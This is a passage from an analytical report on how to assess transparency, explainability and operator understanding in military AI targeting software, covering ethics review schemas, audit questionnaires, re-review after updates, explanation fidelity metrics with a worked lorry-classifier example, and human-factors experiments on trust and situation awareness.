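Some of these ratings require demanding evidence. For the recorder, testers stage possible accidents and try to reconstruct them from the data. They also look for behaviour that the recorded variables miss. This is more than IEEE 7001 requires at its lower levels for investigators. A green rating for operator control requires evidence of how the operator performs in context and under pressure, not just evidence of the system's features. The trial with 40 proposals would supply part of that evidence if the officers took it in realistic conditions.

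Under the framing criterion, the most interesting one for the officer's software, a system gets an amber if it marks possible targets automatically or removes details that give context. It gets a red, the schema's worst rating, if it chooses the targets and leaves a person only the power to reject them, because she is then merely an auditor. She is still in the loop by the usual definition, since nothing happens without her approval, so a procurement official who relied on that label would see no problem with the arrangement.

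The grey rating is a weakness because it removes a criterion from the overall assessment even when that criterion matters. Leaving a criterion out makes sense when, say, a robot has no moving parts that could injure anyone. But a robot is also rated grey on the recorder criterion if its operating constraints are incompatible with having one. A cheap attack drone with no room for a recorder could therefore avoid being assessed on this criterion, although its accidents would be just as hard to investigate. The public opinion criterion has the same problem, since a badly flawed public debate is rated red but a complete lack of debate is rated grey. A reviewer would do better to treat grey as missing evidence for both criteria.

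Christen and colleagues require a stronger justification for a system the more amber and red ratings it receives, but they set no number of red ratings at which it fails. This avoids a false pass mark, but it leaves the hardest step, supplying the justification, to whoever wants the system, and the schema does not cover that step.

*The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* reports a July 2020 trial of the schema on four existing robots and publishes the colour ratings in an appendix. The main example is ANYmal, a four-legged robot that was later part of the winning team in an underground search competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The paper presents the discussion of risks as the main benefit. But a search robot is an easy test for a schema meant to cover weapons, and weapons suppliers are less likely to let their ratings be published.

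In a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, Daniel Trusilo and Thomas Burri sketch how the criteria could be extended to software. They think most of the criteria carry over directly, but a few, such as physical safeguards, do not apply. Others need rewriting, including the one on confining a system to a place and a period, because code does not operate in a physical space. They present this as a starting point and say such tools need more development.

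### Thirteen dimensions and 565 questions

In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) of CNA, the US Navy's federally funded research centre, collected 4,641 concerns from almost 200 existing documents. These included military targeting doctrine, national AI strategies, papers on face recognition and publications by groups that want autonomous weapons banned. The researchers removed duplicates, concerns that autonomy did not cause, concerns that were neither legal nor ethical, and anything that nobody could measure, test or act on. That left 565 "risk elements" (559 according to the report's own documentation page), each worded as a question.

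The team then sorted the questions into 13 groups, which it calls dimensions. Five of them concern transparency most directly:

- **Pre-operational audit logs** document where the data, software and hardware came from, and what people and processes did to them, from before the acquisition until delivery to the fleet.
- **Operational audit logs** record inputs, actions, interactions and outcomes, for legal accountability and for learning lessons.
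- **Test and evaluation adequacy** means that the tests represent the expected environment in its depth, breadth and complexity, as far as practicable.
- **Autonomy training and education** covers whether everyone who develops or uses the system understands it well enough to do their part in preventing illegal or unethical use.
- **Standard semantics and concepts** concerns the use of the same terms by everyone throughout the system's life.

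The other eight dimensions are continuity of legal accountability, degree of autonomy, necessity of autonomy, command and control, the presence of protected people and objects, human-machine teaming, mission duration and geographic extent, and civil and natural rights. Continuity of legal accountability requires a human to be legally accountable at every moment, even when operations move fast. The list has no separate dimension for explainability, which is consistent with its emphasis on records, tests and training.

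Stumborg and colleagues intended the questions for two groups. One is acquisition staff, who can turn a question into a contract requirement. In an invented example, "Can the operator see the age of each source?" would become "The system shall show the operator the age of each source." They recommend going further and making features that enable ethical use a key performance parameter, the Pentagon's term for an attribute so essential that the programme must define it in measurable terms and test it. A supplier would then have to deliver the feature, not just make a vague commitment to traceability.

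The second group is military commanders, who can assemble their own checklist before an operation, much as a pilot does before take-off. If an answer is bad, the system may still be used, but the decision-maker should find an alternative, mitigate the risk, or decide whether to take responsibility for it (CNA, 2022). For example, the officer's commander, who wants the target list cleared by morning, could learn from the checklist that nobody has verified the phone numbers for five weeks and decide to accept the risk. Someone can then be held responsible for that decision, provided the completed checklist is kept.

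The team chose not to rank the questions, with good reason. How often a concern appears in the literature is a poor guide to its importance, which also depends on the mission. The ability to recognise an act of surrender, for example, appeared in only two of the documents. A commander therefore has to choose from 565 unranked questions, most of them answerable with yes or no, and will presumably choose a few dozen. Making that choice involves much of the ethical judgment, so a reviewer should look at which questions the commander left out as well as at the answers.

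Removing untestable concerns causes a different problem. It makes sense for contracts, since no court can enforce a requirement that nobody can check, but it weakens the list's content validity because the list no longer covers those concerns. One concern likely to be dropped is whether officers feel free to challenge the software in front of a superior. A programme could answer all 565 questions well even if its officers do not feel free to do so.

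Some of the defence officials who checked the list objected to questions that ran counter to their own organisation's position, but the team kept those questions. It recommended that the Pentagon maintain an authoritative joint version of the list, settle the conflicts in that version and publish as much of it as possible.

### The Australian method and Athena AI

Australia's method came out of a workshop in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019, attended by 104 people from 45 organisations, including the armed forces, industry, universities and civil society. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants posted ethical hypotheses about military AI on an online platform, voted on them and attached evidence ranging from peer-reviewed papers to Wikipedia. The organisers grouped the results into 20 topics under five "facets": responsibility,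 governance, trust, law and traceability. Kate Devitt, the lead author, had developed the platform, an interest the report declares.

Transparency is a topic under governance, not a facet of its own. Explainability and accountability come under traceability, and testing comes under trust. A reviewer who wanted to know how transparent a system is would have to gather evidence from three of the five facets.

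The method supplies three tools. Developers work through a checklist and record each risk they identify, with its proposed treatment, in a matrix. For larger programmes whose ethical risk exceeds a threshold, the contractor also writes a Legal, Ethical and Assurance Program Plan, which becomes part of the project's documents. A written plan has an advantage over a ticked box because the contractor must set out an argument that someone can dispute later. The drawback is that the contractor is writing about its own product. Whoever scores the ethical risk also determines whether a plan is needed.

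Devitt and colleagues state that their method is the outcome of a single workshop and not an official position of the defence department, and they invite further research. A project team that used the method and found serious problems would still need someone else to stop the project.

*A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), a case study with almost the same title, applies the method to Athena AI, an Australian decision aid for targeting. The developer worked with a specialist organisation, International Weapons Review, on an assurance framework meant to help the system pass an Article 36 review and fit the Australian forces' targeting cycle. So at least one supplier of targeting software has prepared for a weapons review, even though it might have argued that its product only gives advice.

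According to the case study, "all decision logic is visible to the user", including the probability of blast damage, the frontal area of human bodies and the AI's confidence levels. An officer would want these figures, but they are closer to display transparency than to explainability, because a confidence level does not show why the software classified a shape as a launcher.

Tests by people outside the company are more valuable because they can show whether officers use the blast figures or ignore them. A human-factors team at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group evaluated Athena AI's performance, and researchers at the University of the Sunshine Coast worked on measures that relate the method to the country's military ethics doctrine. The human-factors team was independent of the supplier but not of the defence department, and the same Group published the method. That degree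 of independence is probably enough for a buyer, but it would be less persuasive to a foreign government or a sceptical legislator.

### What a tick leaves undecided

Questionnaires of this kind can make a review look more settled than it is, because somebody has to decide several things before the first question: at which stages to audit a system, who takes part, what the accountability is for, who does the auditing and how much to record. Each choice has drawbacks that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show.

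CNA's two dimensions on audit logs show the difficulty. A full history of the data, software and hardware would let an investigator trace a misclassified lorry back to a particular batch of training images. But it would also help an enemy who stole it, by revealing what the system was and was not trained on, and compiling it could keep small suppliers out of the market. A less detailed record is safer and cheaper but may not identify the batch. A supplier with either kind of record could truthfully answer "yes" to "Do you document the origin of your training data?"

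The operational logs are used for both legal accountability and learning lessons, and these purposes can conflict. Crews who expect prosecutors to read the log have a reason to leave out their doubts, which are what the designers most need to hear about. An armed force could keep a separate confidential channel for lessons, but this would withhold some evidence from investigators. Neither arrangement is obviously right, but a reviewer should know which one the force has chosen.

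The choice of auditor involves a similar trade-off between access and independence. An auditor from inside the ministry has clearance and can see the source code, but her promotion may depend on the people whose programme she is examining. An outsider is freer to criticise but may see much less. Including engineers from other fields or people who know the civilian population would bring in concerns that the programme team had missed, although secrecy makes each extra participant harder to admit.

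Checklists are still useful despite these objections, because they at least stop a tired team from forgetting the obvious. But the objections are a reason to record the choice and the argument for it next to each answer, as the makers of the fictional nextVac did when they decided not to aim for a higher transparency level. The Australian assurance plan has room for such arguments, unlike a bare list of yes-or-no answers.

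### Who can refuse approval

None of the instruments described so far gives an ethics reviewer a veto. In the United States, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, comes closest. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. When Stumborg and colleagues wrote, certain weapons also needed approval from the under secretaries for policy and acquisition and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both before formal development and again before fielding.

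The early approval matters for transparency because a log of the software's reasons is far easier to specify before development than to add to a finished weapon. The system is tested between the two approvals. Developmental testing checks whether it works, and operational testing checks whether troops can use it safely and depend on it in near-combat conditions. A test of what officers understand about the system would belong in operational testing.

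For years it was unclear how strict the senior review would be in practice. Stumborg and colleagues reported in December 2021, nine years after the directive came out, that nobody had yet put forward a weapon that required the review. The policy may have discouraged such weapons, or programme managers may have designed systems that stayed just outside its scope.

Trusilo and Burri point out that the 2012 directive, as updated in 2017, excluded autonomous systems for cyberspace operations. They cite a United Nations research institute's explanation that the drafters needed the directive urgently and that covering cyber systems would have delayed it. The law on weapons reviews can still apply to a cyber weapon, but Trusilo and Burri found that autonomy was not part of such reviews.

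*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) treats the directive as still in force for all lethal autonomous weapons in May 2025. It criticises the directive for setting high-level goals, such as human judgment and resistance to attack, without specifying how they apply to modern systems that adapt. It also criticises "meaningful human control", the phrase many states prefer, because it has no measurable criteria for what is meaningful when events move fast. The paper reports warnings, some from within the defence industry, that weapons may enter service without rigorous review.

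Because the phrase is vague, a senior official could read the officer's entry of 31 out of 40 as proof of appropriate human judgment or as proof that officers are guessing on about one target in four. Officials may want that flexibility, since a level of understanding adequate for defending a ship against missiles could be far too low for choosing buildings to strike in a city. But a reviewer could keep the flexibility and still ask them to set a minimum for each use before the trial.

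Britain's 2024 guidance goes further in what it proposes. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation*, it calls for operator certification, third-party audits and red lines, meaning specific decisions that nobody may delegate to a machine. The paper calls this a promising start but says the guidance also gives too little detail about adaptive systems. Operator certification is probably the most useful of these proposals for transparency, because an examiner would have to find out what a particular person understands. How much the audits reveal would depend on who conducts them and what the auditors may see.

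The paper recommends pairing any oversight framework with rigorous tests of how the system behaves. The failures it lists as possible under either the American or the international phrase include over-reliance on opaque software and institutional pressure not to challenge a flawed output. Testing the software alone would not expose that pressure, so the test would also have to include the officer, her commander and a deadline.

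### When the system changes after the review

All these reviews describe a system as it was on a particular day, but software usually changes soon afterward. Trusilo and Burri note that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, calls for a new legal review after any significant change to a means or method of warfare. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* says that Directive 3000.09 also aims for review after model updates.

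It is hard to tell which changes are "significant". Suppose the supplier of the officer's software retrains it on new drone footage. The manual, screen and log stay the same, so every feature an assessor ticked is still there. But the software might now rank buildings by different signs, and the officers' understanding of it would be out of date without their knowing. A redesigned screen could also halve the number of officers who notice the age of a source, even if the ranking stayed the same. Reviewers who checked only the model or only the features would miss one of these changes.

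Systems that keep learning in the field are even harder to assess, because no single update triggers a review. Trusilo and Burri warn that a state could stop complying with the law of armed conflict once an autonomous cyber weapon goes beyond or modifies its predicted behaviour. Freezing the learning before deployment gives reviewers a fixed version to examine, but Trusilo and Burri add that a frozen system can still behave in unexpected ways.

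A review can also become obsolete when a system's surroundings change, even if its software stays the same. Christen and colleagues want the whole schema applied again when a robot moves between the military and the police. They do not regard a green rating as permanent even for a system that remains in the same setting, because better simulation methods may later expose faults that the first evaluator could not have found.

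One practical response is to repeat the trial after each update and compare the results. Suppose officers named the sources correctly for 31 of 40 proposals before the update and for 27 of 40 comparable proposals after it. This drop is weak evidence of a decline, because chance would produce a gap of four or more in over a third of such comparisons even if the update had changed nothing. A drop to 22 would be much stronger evidence, since chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty.

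Small trials catch only large deteriorations. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from about 78 per cent to 68 at the usual level of statistical significance, the reviewer would need roughly 300 proposals before the update and 300 after it. No armed force will run a trial that large for a supplier that issues a new version every fortnight. A force could instead run the full trial for major versions and a shorter one for the rest. Before the first update, it would set a written rule for how large a drop suspends the software's use.

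Better records would reduce the work of reviewing updates. Conn and colleagues propose a database with an entry for each of a weapon's capabilities. If an update affected facial recognition but not navigation, a reviewer could see this and repeat only the tests that depended on facial recognition. This works if the capabilities are separate. When one model does several jobs, as in much recent software, retraining it for one may alter the others, so the reviewer has to test them all again.

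## Measuring the quality of explanations

If the officer's software passes its review and displays a reason beside each target it proposes, that reason needs testing too. In many systems, a separate procedure generates the explanation after the model produces its output, so the explanation can be clear and plausible but still misdescribe what the model did.

### How software produces an explanation

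Some models are easy to explain. *The comparative ethics of artificial-intelligence methods for military applications* (Rowe, 2022) gives the example of software that follows explicit rules and judges a vehicle hostile because it has an adversary's markings and is in an area that adversary controls. The software can list the facts and rules it used, and there are usually few enough for a person to follow. A neural network has no such list because it decides by performing a very long calculation and checking whether the result passes a threshold.

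One way round this is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one. A widely used method called LIME builds a new surrogate for each decision. Take an invented classifier that tells missile launchers from civilian lorries in drone images. It gives one lorry a "launcher" score of 0.9, and anything above 0.5 goes on the officer's list. LIME explains the score in four steps:

1. It divides the image into regions, here the cab, the load, the ground and the sky.
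2. It makes many copies of the image with some regions hidden, and runs the classifier on each copy.
3. It fits a simple weighted sum to the scores, counting copies that resemble the original more heavily.
4. It reports the regions with the largest weights.

The lorry is in fact carrying irrigation pipes along a dirt track. In the training images, launchers stood on dirt and civilian lorries on tarmac, so the classifier learned to associate a long load on dirt with launchers. Hiding either the load or the ground lowers the score to 0.1, while hiding the cab or the sky does not change it. If every copy counts equally, the best-fitting surrogate starts at −0.1 and adds 0.4 for each of the load and the ground that is visible.

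| Load | Ground | Classifier's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.1 | −0.1 |

A heat map, or saliency map, presents similar information by colouring the influential regions of the image. A program can set the colours from the regions' surrogate weights or from how much a small change to each pixel would alter the score. With the weights above, the load and the ground would be equally bright.

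### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity is the agreement between an explanation and the model it describes. For a surrogate, the simplest measure is the share of test inputs on which it gives the same answer as the model:

fidelity = inputs with the same answer ÷ inputs tested

Here the surrogate scores 4 ÷ 4, or 100 per cent, because both columns exceed 0.5 only in the first row. A stricter measure compares the scores themselves:

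R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between model and surrogate) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the model's scores and their average)

This gives 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.67. The surrogate scores below 1 because it assigns 0.4 to the load on its own, although a load without dirt adds nothing to the classifier's score. Rowe warns of this problem with neural networks, where correlations between factors often matter more than the individual factors. A supplier who claims "100 per cent fidelity" should therefore have to state the formula and the inputs.

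Stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations. A common measure takes an input x, tries many slightly altered versions x′, and finds the largest value of this ratio:

change in the explanation ÷ change in the input = ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ÷ ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the explanation written as a list of numbers, such as the region weights, and the double bars mean distance. A lower value indicates a more stable explanation. LIME also generates its altered copies at random, so a tester should run it several times on the same image to see whether the weights change.

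Explanations can be stable without being informative. A program that always answered "because it looks like a launcher" would be perfectly stable but give the officer no information. Unstable explanations can also be accurate, since a model whose output changes between two nearly identical video frames should produce different explanations for them. The tester should check whether the model's own score changed before treating instability as a fault.

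### How an explanation can persuade and mislead

Suppose the supplier wants a tidy screen and highlights only the strongest region. The random copies happen to give the load a weight of 0.41 and the ground 0.39, so the software highlights only the load. The officer sees a bright patch over some long tubes on the back of a lorry. She would have looked there herself, so she concludes that the software has recognised launch tubes.

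She might approve a strike on a farmer's pipes. She also has no reason to suspect that the software will miss a real launcher parked on a paved road.

One test of a saliency map is to hide the region it highlights and see whether the classifier's score falls. In this example, the score drops from 0.9 to 0.1, so the map passes. The opposite test keeps the highlighted region and hides everything else. If that region accounted for the classification, the score would stay high, but it again drops to 0.1, so the map fails. The highlighted region is therefore necessary for the high score but not sufficient, which a reviewer who ran only the first test would miss.

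Both tests are flawed because an image with grey patches may resemble nothing in the training data, so the patches themselves could lower the score. Filming the same lorry on dirt and on tarmac would be slower but far more convincing.

The result of a stability test also depends on what the tester measures. If the weights in the next video frame are 0.39 for the load and 0.41 for the ground, they have hardly changed, but the highlight jumps from the pipes to the track. For a reviewer, the highlight matters more than the weights because it is the explanation the officer sees.

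Even an accurate heat map shows only which parts of an image a model relied on, not what it detected there. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heat maps of the same picture of a dog look remarkably similar, although one shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. Anyone who saw only the first would probably find it reassuring. As a simple check, a reviewer can request the map for a wrong answer and compare it with the map for the answer the system gave.

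### Counting the questions that an explanation answers

A faithful and stable explanation can still fail to tell the officer what she wants to know. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) has an annex listing properties that military AI should have, with suggested metrics. For explainability, it proposes measuring how relevant a piece of information is to a fixed set of "archetypal questions", such as why, how and what if.

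The annex gives the metric one sentence and a footnote, which points to *An objective metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2023). Sovrano and Vitali call their measure the Degree of Explainability. They build on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's idea that explaining is a way of answering questions, and add that a good explanation answers several basic questions at once.

To calculate the score, an assessor lists the aspects that need explaining and the archetypal questions. Software then splits the explanation into short clauses and discards near-duplicates. For each aspect and question, a language model gives every clause about that aspect a relevance score from 0 to 1, based on how close the clause and the question are in meaning. The remaining steps are arithmetic:

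1. For each aspect and question, add up the relevance scores that reach a set threshold.
2. For each question, average these sums over all the aspects. The resulting list, with one figure per question, is the Degree of Explainability.
3. Average the list to get a single figure.

Sovrano and Vitali apply this measure to the sentence "angina happens when some part of your heart does not get enough oxygen". The aspects are heart, stroke, vessel, disease, angina and symptom. The sentence scores 0.57 for "why" and "how", 0.59 for "what effect" and 0 for "who", with an overall average of 0.29. An unrelated sentence about having an article accepted by a journal correctly scores 0 on the same aspects.

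In the lorry example, the software explains, "I classified the lorry as a launcher because of the long tubes on its back." The calculation uses invented relevance scores and a threshold of 0.5, and covers four aspects (the lorry, the load, the ground and the source of the image) and two questions ("why" and "what if"). For "why", the explanation scores 0.8 on the lorry, 0.7 on the load and 0 on the other two aspects, which averages (0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 4 = 0.375. Nothing reaches the threshold for "what if", so that question scores 0 and the average across both questions is about 0.19.

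If the supplier adds the false sentence "The ground played no part in this", and it scores 0.9 for "why" on the ground, the average for "why" rises to 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.6 and the overall figure to 0.30. The metric cannot detect the error because Sovrano and Vitali's definition assumes that the information is correct. It needs to be used with a fidelity test, which the annex's entry on explainability does not include.

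The score also has no upper limit, because each new relevant clause adds to the sum. It therefore has no natural pass mark, and a longer explanation tends to score higher even if the officer has twenty seconds to read it. Sovrano and Vitali used a quiz to test whether people better understand explanations with higher scores. This is useful evidence about comprehension but not about decisions under pressure.

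Sovrano and Vitali admit that the final average is naive because it gives all questions and aspects the same weight. They cite research suggesting that people care most about "why", but they regard equal weights as probably the only objective option. That claim is too strong, since equal weighting is also a choice. *Metrics, Explainability and the European AI Act Proposal* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2022) argues that a metric for that law should be "goal-aware", and the officer's goal makes some questions far more important than others. The figures for each question are therefore more useful to a reviewer than their average. The reviewer should also choose the aspects herself, because a supplier who left out the ground would get a better score for the same explanation.

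The annex also gives no way to grade the explanations produced by LIME and COVAR, the methods it suggests for interpretability. For a transparency score, it cites a software company's blog and lists five factors, including documentation and algorithmic explanations, but provides no weights or formula.

### Predictability as the alternative

Wood argues that reviewers should put much less emphasis on explanations. When a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. Reading them beforehand does not help much either, because angles, temperatures and lighting will vary, and a list of everything that might matter would be too long to use. When a person supervises the weapon, a short explanation leaves out factors that may be decisive, and a full one takes more time and expertise than the supervisor has.

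Wood's alternative is for one trained handler to work closely with one system, as soldiers do with their combat dogs. A handler cannot read the dog's mind but learns when it will behave and when it won't. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, and doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same. He worries that explanations will encourage armed forces to skip this training and give any system to any operator.

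An indicator that fits Wood's view would test whether officers can predict the software's mistakes. The reviewer could show officers 40 new images and ask them to predict, for each one, whether the classifier will get it right. If it gets 36 right, an officer who always answers "right" will be correct 90 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the classifier. The reviewer should therefore report how many of the four errors each officer predicted, and how often the officer predicted an error that did not occur, instead of overall accuracy.

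The European Defence Agency's annex contains useful companion measures under reliability. They cover the system's performance on data that differs somewhat from its training data, its ability to recognise data that differs greatly, and the quality of its confidence estimates. If the estimates are accurate, about nine in ten proposals given 90 per cent confidence should be correct.

One weakness of the dog comparison is that a handler gets to know a dog over years, whereas an update can replace a classifier overnight. An officer also learns from experience only about failures that have already occurred. If every launcher in training stood on dirt and every lorry on tarmac, the officer would see the classifier perform perfectly and expect it to continue. A faithful explanation could reveal, before anyone was hurt, that the classifier was relying on the ground surface. Wood could reply that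 finding such errors is the designers' job, and he agrees that explanations help them do it. But the weapons reviewer has to check the designers' work, and so needs those explanations too.

Wood's main historical case supports only part of his argument. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook it for a fighter. Wood blames failures of teamwork and communication, and notes that nothing about the ship's Aegis combat system was inherently impossible to explain. But according to the account he quotes, a poor human-machine interface was also to blame. The case therefore counts against relying on explainability, but it is a good reason to measure display transparency.

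Arthur Holland Michel's 2020 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research distinguishes two kinds of predictability. A drone that maps tunnels may be technically predictable and very reliable, but its operators still can't know exactly what it will do because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that this is equally true of a soldier sent into them, and that the real test is whether people can predict the response to a given situation.

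Holland Michel's preference for understandability as well as predictability suggests two indicators. Testers could run the drone repeatedly through known tunnels and measure how much its behaviour varies, then ask the crew to predict what it will do at a junction they have not seen. The variation is easy to measure, but it is also easy to overrate because it applies only to the test conditions. The accuracy of the predictions depends on who is in the crew, so a result from engineers would not apply to newly trained conscripts.

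### Explanations for accountability

Predicting a system's behaviour does not help much after an unexpected strike. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, a paper from the organisation Article 36, treats being able to understand a system's inner workings as an ethical principle. It notes that civilian rules already require explicability, both of systems and towards people harmed by automated processing. A similar legal requirement for weapons would rule out some opaque systems and give reviewers and courts something to examine in the rest.

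Article 36 does not expect soldiers to become programmers. In a podcast, the organisation says that users must understand a weapon's effects, and that systems too unpredictable for legal and ethical decisions should be prohibited. Wood's position on this is similar. They differ mainly over investigation, which Wood leaves to troubleshooters and Article 36 treats as part of accountability for the use of force.

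The Asser Institute's *Performance or explainability* summarises the view of the researchers Kwik and van Engers that it is difficult to hold someone legally accountable for an outcome they could not reasonably have foreseen. If nobody can explain why a model struck a lorry, everyone involved may claim that they could not have foreseen it.

A suitable indicator for accountability would be the share of staged accidents in which an independent investigator, using the system's explanations and records, finds the cause the testers planted. In the pipe lorry case, the explanation "it detected tubes" would fail and "it responded to a long load on dirt" would pass. Fluent prose alone is much less likely to produce a good score on this indicator than on a count of answered questions.

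A correct explanation of what caused an error does not establish who was responsible for it. The developer may have chosen poor images, or the commander may have ignored a warning about them. An explanation that arrives only after a strike also doesn't show that the officer could have foreseen the error. A ban on opaque systems would need a threshold for how much opacity is too much. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that unpredictability should affect how, when and where such weapons may be used, but that it does not justify a blanket conclusion about them.

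NATO's first AI strategy, which its 30 member governments adopted, combines "Explainability and Traceability" in a single principle for military AI. The two are linked in practice because an explanation is of little use to an investigator if nobody can tell which model version and image it refers to. An indicator for the joint principle could be the share of past proposals for which an auditor can retrieve the image, the model version and the explanation the officer saw, then rerun the model and get the same result.

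Combining explainability and traceability in one principle encourages a single score, which can hide a gap in either property, just as an average can. The European Defence Agency lists the two separately but blurs the boundary by including the origin of data under explainability. It also suggests implementing human oversight as a measure for traceability, the same confusion as in the medical catalogue.

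Secrecy limits the principle further. If an enemy learned that the classifier depends on dirt, it could park its launchers on tarmac. Rowe notes that explanations may reveal classified data and suggests showing unclassified precedents instead (similar past cases with the same conclusion). That protects sources, but someone has to define "similar", and a supplier could pick precedents that make its system look good.

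### Whether explanations improve decisions

Wood argues from cases and analogies. Rowe considers explanation the best remedy for many ethical problems in military AI, and argues from how different algorithms work. Sovrano and Vitali measured quiz answers. None of this work establishes whether officers make better decisions with an explanation than without one, and neither does the European Defence Agency's 2025 annex. The agency values explanations partly because they make a system seem more trustworthy to users, but an explanation can increase trust in a bad proposal as easily as in a good one.

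An experiment would need to separate those effects. Three groups of officers could review the same mix of sound and faulty proposals, one with no explanation, one with the software's real explanation, and one with a plausible explanation that the testers made up. If the made-up explanations raised approvals as much as the real ones did, officers would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Testers could also compare versions of the real explanation. For the pipe lorry, they could test whether officers reject the target more often when the explanation highlights both the load and the dirt track than when it highlights only the load.

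## Measuring what operators understand and when they rely on the system

Human-factors researchers measure what operators understand separately from how much they rely on the system. An officer who approves a bad target after reading the system's explanation may have misunderstood the explanation, or she may have understood it and trusted the system too much. A clearer explanation would help in the first case but might do nothing in the second. Most of this research takes place in simulators, where testers control the display and know which recommendations are wrong.

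### Three levels: what, why and what next

Many of the experiments use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, call an interface transparent to the extent that it helps an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. An agent here is any software or robot that acts or makes recommendations with some independence. Building on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, the model divides the information on a display into three levels:

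- **Level 1** covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- **Level 2** covers why, including its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3** covers what it expects to happen, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

On the officer's screen, level 1 would show which building the software proposes. Level 2 would add that the proposal rests mainly on a phone record and that the software excluded buildings near a hospital. Level 3 would add an estimate of how many people will be inside at the planned time, and how uncertain that estimate is.

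*System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) reports that many failures of situation awareness begin when the interface does not present basic information clearly, so Level 1 matters.

These levels are kinds of information, not grades like the levels in IEEE 7001. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, which are levels 1 and 3. A supplier who advertises "level 3 transparency" could mean a screen that shows all three kinds of information or one that shows predictions without reasons, so a reviewer has to ask which.

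Chen and colleagues want transparency to produce calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is, rather than simply more trust. If the display reveals that the agent is unreliable, trust should fall. If officers report in a supplier's survey that they trust the software more since its redesign, that counts as evidence for the redesign only if the software deserved more trust than it was getting before.

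They do expect a drawback, because each addition to the screen gives the operator more to read. They suggest that software can offset some of this by doing calculations for her, such as estimating the chance of success, and by combining the results in one graphic.

### Pausing the simulation

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s. The tester stops the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks a few short questions. The simulation then resumes, and the tester later marks the answers against the simulator's own records. For the officer, the questions might be:

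- What was the main source for the last proposal, and how old was it?
- Why did the software rank this building above the one next door?
- Would the software still propose the building if the phone record turned out to be wrong?

The questions follow the three levels, so scoring them separately shows where an officer's understanding fails. An officer who answers only the first question correctly has read the screen but hasn't worked out how the software behaves.

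Blanking the screen makes this partly a memory test. An operator who has forgotten the age of a source but knows where to look it up may still do her job well. She may also learn from the questions what the testers consider important, and start watching the age of sources more closely than on an ordinary shift. Testers can instead leave the screen on, ask one question at a time and record how long she takes to answer. This is closer to real work, although answering the questions becomes one more task.

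The test covers only part of what an operator needs. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* describes six dimensions of human control from NATO research. Three concern knowledge: understanding the situation, understanding the system and predicting its behaviour. The others are freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, and enough time to do so. Diplomats have begun to call control "nominal" when a person lacks such means and is present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame.

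Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Because people judge their own workload imperfectly, testers may add a second task, such as answering radio calls, and see whether the operator slows down. Some also track the operator's eyes. To measure trust, researchers ask operators how far they agree with statements about the system, or watch whether they follow its advice. The two methods can give quite different results.

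### What happened when researchers changed the display

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-UxV Management*, had participants direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second choice. Each participant worked with three versions of the display. One gave only level 1 information, another added the agent's reasoning, and the last also added uncertainty. The National Academies reproduce the main results:

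| Information added to the display | Change in correct use of the agent | Change in correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +11% | +12% |
| Uncertainty | +2% | +14% |

The reasoning helped participants follow good advice and reject bad advice. Displaying uncertainty helped little with following good advice but much more with rejecting bad advice, which overseers are there to catch. Participants also trusted the agent more as transparency increased, and they did not report a higher workload. But they always had a second plan ready when they doubted the first. An officer looking at a single proposed building has no alternative to choose, and so needs more confidence to reject the proposal.

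Other experiments support the general finding but differ in the details. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which more transparency improved performance without necessarily raising workload. Trust also rose, but stopped rising once the display included uncertainty. A report from Australia's DST Group, the defence research organisation that helped to test Athena AI, compares several such studies. In one, trust rose only when participants saw uncertainty information, while in another it rose when they saw the agent's reasoning, and adding uncertainty information did not raise it further. Uncertainty information also made one interface seem less usable, although Mercado and colleagues had found the opposite.

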